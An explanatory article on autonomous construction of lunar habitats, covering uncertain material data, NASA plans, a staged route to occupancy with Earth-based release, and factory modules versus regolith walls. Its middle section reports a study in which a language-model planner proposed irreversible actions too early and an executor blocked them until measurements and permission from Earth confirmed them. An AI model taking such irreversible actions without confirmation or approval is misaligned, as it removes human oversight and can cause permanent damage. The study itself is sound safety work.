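An optimiser treats every number in its brief as equally reliable. If the brief gives the tensile strength of sintered regolith as 3 MPa, the optimiser will thin the wall to the minimum that strength allows, whether the figure came from 299 tests or from a guess. Each input should carry its source, its range and one of three labels: measured at the site, measured elsewhere or assumed. The design must satisfy every hard limit at the unfavourable end of each input's range.

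Suppose the brief gives the strength as assumed, between 0.5 and 5 MPa, and asks for a safety factor of 3. The wall of the example habitat would have to be

400 × 3 / 500 = 2.4 m thick

before any allowance for doors or temperature, and a wall that thick would need a more exact formula as well. That may be a good reason to put steel or fibre from Earth in the wall, or to spend the next mission on testing. Either conclusion is more useful than a slim wall based on a guess.

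A design that depends on assumed values can still proceed to trial pieces. Its status for occupancy should stay "not completed" until measurements replace the assumptions. Only a person outside the design team should be able to change a label. The brief should also reserve some sensors and test time for failures that nobody has listed, since a check against known failure modes would not have found the gas under the Starship pad.

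### Autonomous construction: plans and completed tests

In March 2026 NASA announced a base near the Moon's south pole. It also paused Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, and intends to reuse Gateway's components on the surface, according to Astronomy's *NASA’s $30B plan to build a Moon base* (2026). The base's three phases would deliver about 4, 60 and 150 tonnes to the surface, with people living there continuously only in the third. Large-scale digging, compacting and site preparation still need new technology and better data on regolith, according to NASA's guide. One robotics target for the first phase is to unload and handle 10 kg of cargo. Covering a habitat 8 m wide and 10 m long with Turyshev's thickness of shielding would mean moving at least 500 tonnes of regolith.

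NASA's main construction demonstration is called DiLE-ARCon. Robots would build a structure such as a barrier against rocket exhaust, joining the parts by welding or with mechanical fasteners. The test is planned for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, in a vacuum chamber on Earth with imitation regolith and realistic lighting. Temperature will not be controlled, so engineers would learn little from the test about the thermal stresses described above. In February 2026, NASA was still seeking partners for the proposed project, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks partners for autonomous lunar robotic construction demo* (2026).

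Hilburger, Gelino and Mueller (2026), in *Lunar Innovation Park*, outline five robotic missions, each carrying about 625 kg of payload. The first three set up power, communications and landing sites. The fourth builds an unpressurised 9 m³ shelter for equipment, and the fifth builds a reusable landing pad. This order is sensible because an equipment shelter can fail without killing anyone. Hilburger and colleagues describe many of the technologies as nearly mature. They also report that China plans to make a regolith brick on the Moon in 2028 by melting the soil with concentrated sunlight.

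The completed work is mostly simulation. *A simulation framework for autonomous lunar construction work* (Linde, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) simulates an excavator and a dump truck moving regolith and digging the ground to a set shape. The planning program has no access to the true state of the simulated site and works from what the machines report, as it would on the Moon. The simulation measures time and energy but does not test whether the ground would support a building.

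### A planner that must verify before it commits

A robot at a base with no crew will meet faults that nobody wrote a procedure for. Language models can improvise a repair, but they may act on a false assumption. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Tsinghua University, proposes a rule that lets a model plan freely but stops it from doing permanent damage based on such an assumption.

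In one test mission, a power unit has tripped because a module inside it failed, and the spare listed in the inventory is also faulty. The only working modules are in units that are switched on. Pulling one out destroys its connector, so the robot needs permission from Earth. Getting permission takes about five minutes and becomes impossible once Earth sets.

The executor, the program that carries out the plan, sorts every action into one of two classes:

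- It allows a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's conditions is false. A wrong guess costs only time.
- It allows an irreversible action only after measurements have confirmed every condition, including permission from Earth where the rules require it.

Inventory records and the model's own statements never count as confirmation. When a condition is unconfirmed, the program picks the quickest set of measurements that fits the time left. If a measurement is inconclusive, the condition stays unconfirmed. If the robot has no safe way left to take a necessary irreversible step, it stops and reports which action is blocked. Huang and colleagues prove that if the sensors are correct and the action model is accurate, the robot cannot take an irreversible action based on a false condition, whatever the planner proposes.

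Under the rule, the robot took no hazardous action in 21,000 simplified trials with accurate sensors, including some with entirely false inventory records or a planner that made deliberate errors. Under a rival rule that lets the robot act on any assumption not known to be false, it took a hazardous action in about 7% of trials. In 58 runs in a physics simulation, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner, the model proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor held back all 23. The robot carried out all 21 such proposals under the rival rule, and eight of them were hazardous.

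The extra checks before irreversible steps added little time, because most were a single reading of a serial plate, which took 5.7 seconds. The robot also finished 20 of 21 runs with unexpected faults or obstacles, while two conventional systems with procedures written in advance finished none. After seeing the faults, engineers spent between 39 minutes and nearly four hours revising those procedures. In a retest of six missions, one conventional system then solved four and the other solved all six.

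Ten of the 58 runs did not end in success. In four, the robot stopped because the request for permission from Earth was refused or came too late. In five, it had dropped an item where it could not pick it up with any of its skills. In one, it had finished the job but could not confirm the result.

The guarantee depends on accurate sensors, and 0.7% of the simulated robot's readings were wrong. The simplified trials produced no hazardous action at error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. Those errors were independent, but on the Moon, dust or a low sun could distort several readings at once, which Huang and colleagues plan to study next. They also stopped the mission clock during the model's planning calls, which took about 12 minutes in a typical run, long enough to miss a deadline for contacting Earth. With the clock running, the robot would stay safe but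 finish fewer repairs.

The study covers maintenance and deliveries and includes only two irreversible actions. Construction has many more, such as sintering a layer, burying a joint, and filling a habitat with air for the first time. Someone has to recognise each of these as irreversible and correctly list the conditions to confirm before it. If the list for burying a joint includes "joint welded" but omits "weld tested", the executor will approve burying a bad joint because every listed condition has been confirmed.

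### A staged route to occupancy

Without a building code or a record of past failures, evidence that a structure is safe has to come from the structure itself and from pieces made the same way. Robots can collect most of this evidence before anyone arrives. The numbers below are examples.

| Stage | Work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Test local material | Make samples at the site, in the vacuum, and break them at the highest and lowest expected temperatures | Enough results to set a design strength and its scatter |
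| Build trial pieces | Make full-thickness wall sections with a joint and an opening, using the same machines and settings as the habitat | Shape and position match the drawings |
| Load them to failure | Pull the pieces apart, some new and some after repeated heating and cooling | The weakest piece exceeds the required strength by the stated factor |
| Pressurise the habitat | Raise the pressure in steps to 1.5 times working pressure, with nobody nearby | No cracks, and leakage below the limit |
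| Leave it empty | Hold working pressure for six lunar days and nights, about six months, then repeat the overpressure test | No growth in leaks or cracks, and life support recovers from simulated faults |
| Admit people | Start with a small crew and a short stay, with a refuge they can reach in time | Written release by a named authority on Earth |

The trial pieces must be broken because, as Dyke and colleagues point out, cameras and scanners can find flaws but cannot measure strength. This requires sending a testing machine to the Moon or building one there.

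The overpressure test loads the actual wall, with its particular flaws, which a calculation cannot do. Suppose habitats built by one method have an average strength of twice the working load, with a standard deviation of 25% of that average. About 1 in 44 would burst at working pressure. A test at 1.5 times working pressure would burst about 1 in 6, but with nobody inside. A habitat that passed would have to lose a third of its strength before it failed in use. The test can lengthen small cracks, which is one reason to repeat it after the thermal cycles and to measure leakage each time.

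Engineers on Earth often test pressure vessels with water, which releases little energy if the vessel breaks. On the Moon they would probably have to use gas. Filling the 500 m³ habitat to 150 kPa takes about 900 kg of air, nearly a quarter of the mass NASA plans to land in its first phase. If the wall burst, the gas would be lost, and fragments could travel a long way in the low gravity.

Fast deterioration shows up during the months the habitat stands empty, but a rare event such as a strong moonquake may not happen in that time. Even after six cycles without a failure, the chance of failure per cycle could still be as high as about 39%, at 95% confidence. The crew therefore needs the refuge for as long as the habitat is in use. NASA also lists running an unoccupied habitat among the functions that still need work.

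Inspectors would work from Earth, with the same control of the cameras and the same independent measurements that they need on a building site. Communication links will sometimes fail when they are needed. At the polar site in Huang and colleagues' simulation, Earth stays below the horizon for 13.4 days at a time, and messages between Earth and Mars take minutes to arrive. The robots must wait at a hold point until they receive the release, even if that leaves them idle for two weeks.

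Turyshev proposes similar gates for whole settlements. Before the first crew leaves Earth, the destination must already have working protection, power, life support, reserves, and either a way back or a refuge. Cargo counts toward this requirement only once it has been commissioned there.

### Factory modules or local walls

The alternative is to build the pressure shell in a factory, test it on Earth, land it and use robots only to cover it with regolith. The calculations favour this for the first crews. An aluminium alloy with a strength of 400 MPa and a safety factor of 2 can carry the same hoop tension in a wall only

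400 × 2 / 400 = 2 mm thick

where 400 kN per metre is the same as 400 newtons per millimetre. That is under 6 kg per square metre, compared with more than a tonne for half a metre of sintered regolith. A real module is several times heavier because it needs frames, doors and protection from meteoroids, but the part that holds the air is still light enough to launch. The heavy part is the shielding, which needs little strength, and robots can pile that up from the ground outside.

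Engineers can also test a module above its working pressure, inspect every weld and repair any defects before launch, under existing NASA standards. If a robot then heaps the regolith badly, the crew may get too much radiation, but the module will still hold its air. The specification must still require that the shielding not bury a radiator, block a hatch or hide a joint that someone will need to inspect. The regolith's weight could also buckle a thin shell that has lost pressure. A separate frame can carry the regolith and leave a gap for access.

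The case for local construction is stronger when a structure's size matters more than its ability to resist tension. A landing pad 20 m square and half a metre thick would weigh about 500 tonnes, more than twice the payload of all three phases of NASA's plan, although Hilburger and colleagues mention the option of bringing a light heat-resistant surface from Earth. Rockets limit the width of a rigid module, and a growing settlement cannot import every room. Local industry takes time to reduce deliveries, though. In one of Turyshev's examples, a plant making 100 tonnes of products a year cuts deliveries over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but it takes three years to start up.

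*A Summary of Technical Requirements, Environmental Factors, and Loading for Lunar Infrastructure* compares eight types of habitat on 23 criteria and ranks structures made of modular blocks as the most viable. This ranking depends on the criteria and their weights. Blocks have one clear safety advantage because robots can break a few from each batch to test their strength before using the rest.

The two approaches can also be used in sequence. Crews could live in factory-built modules while robots build pads, walls and equipment shelters from regolith, and engineers record every crack and collapse. After some years, that record would provide measured strengths and known failures for the first lunar code. A pressurised regolith habitat could then start at the first stage of the table with far fewer assumed values in its brief.
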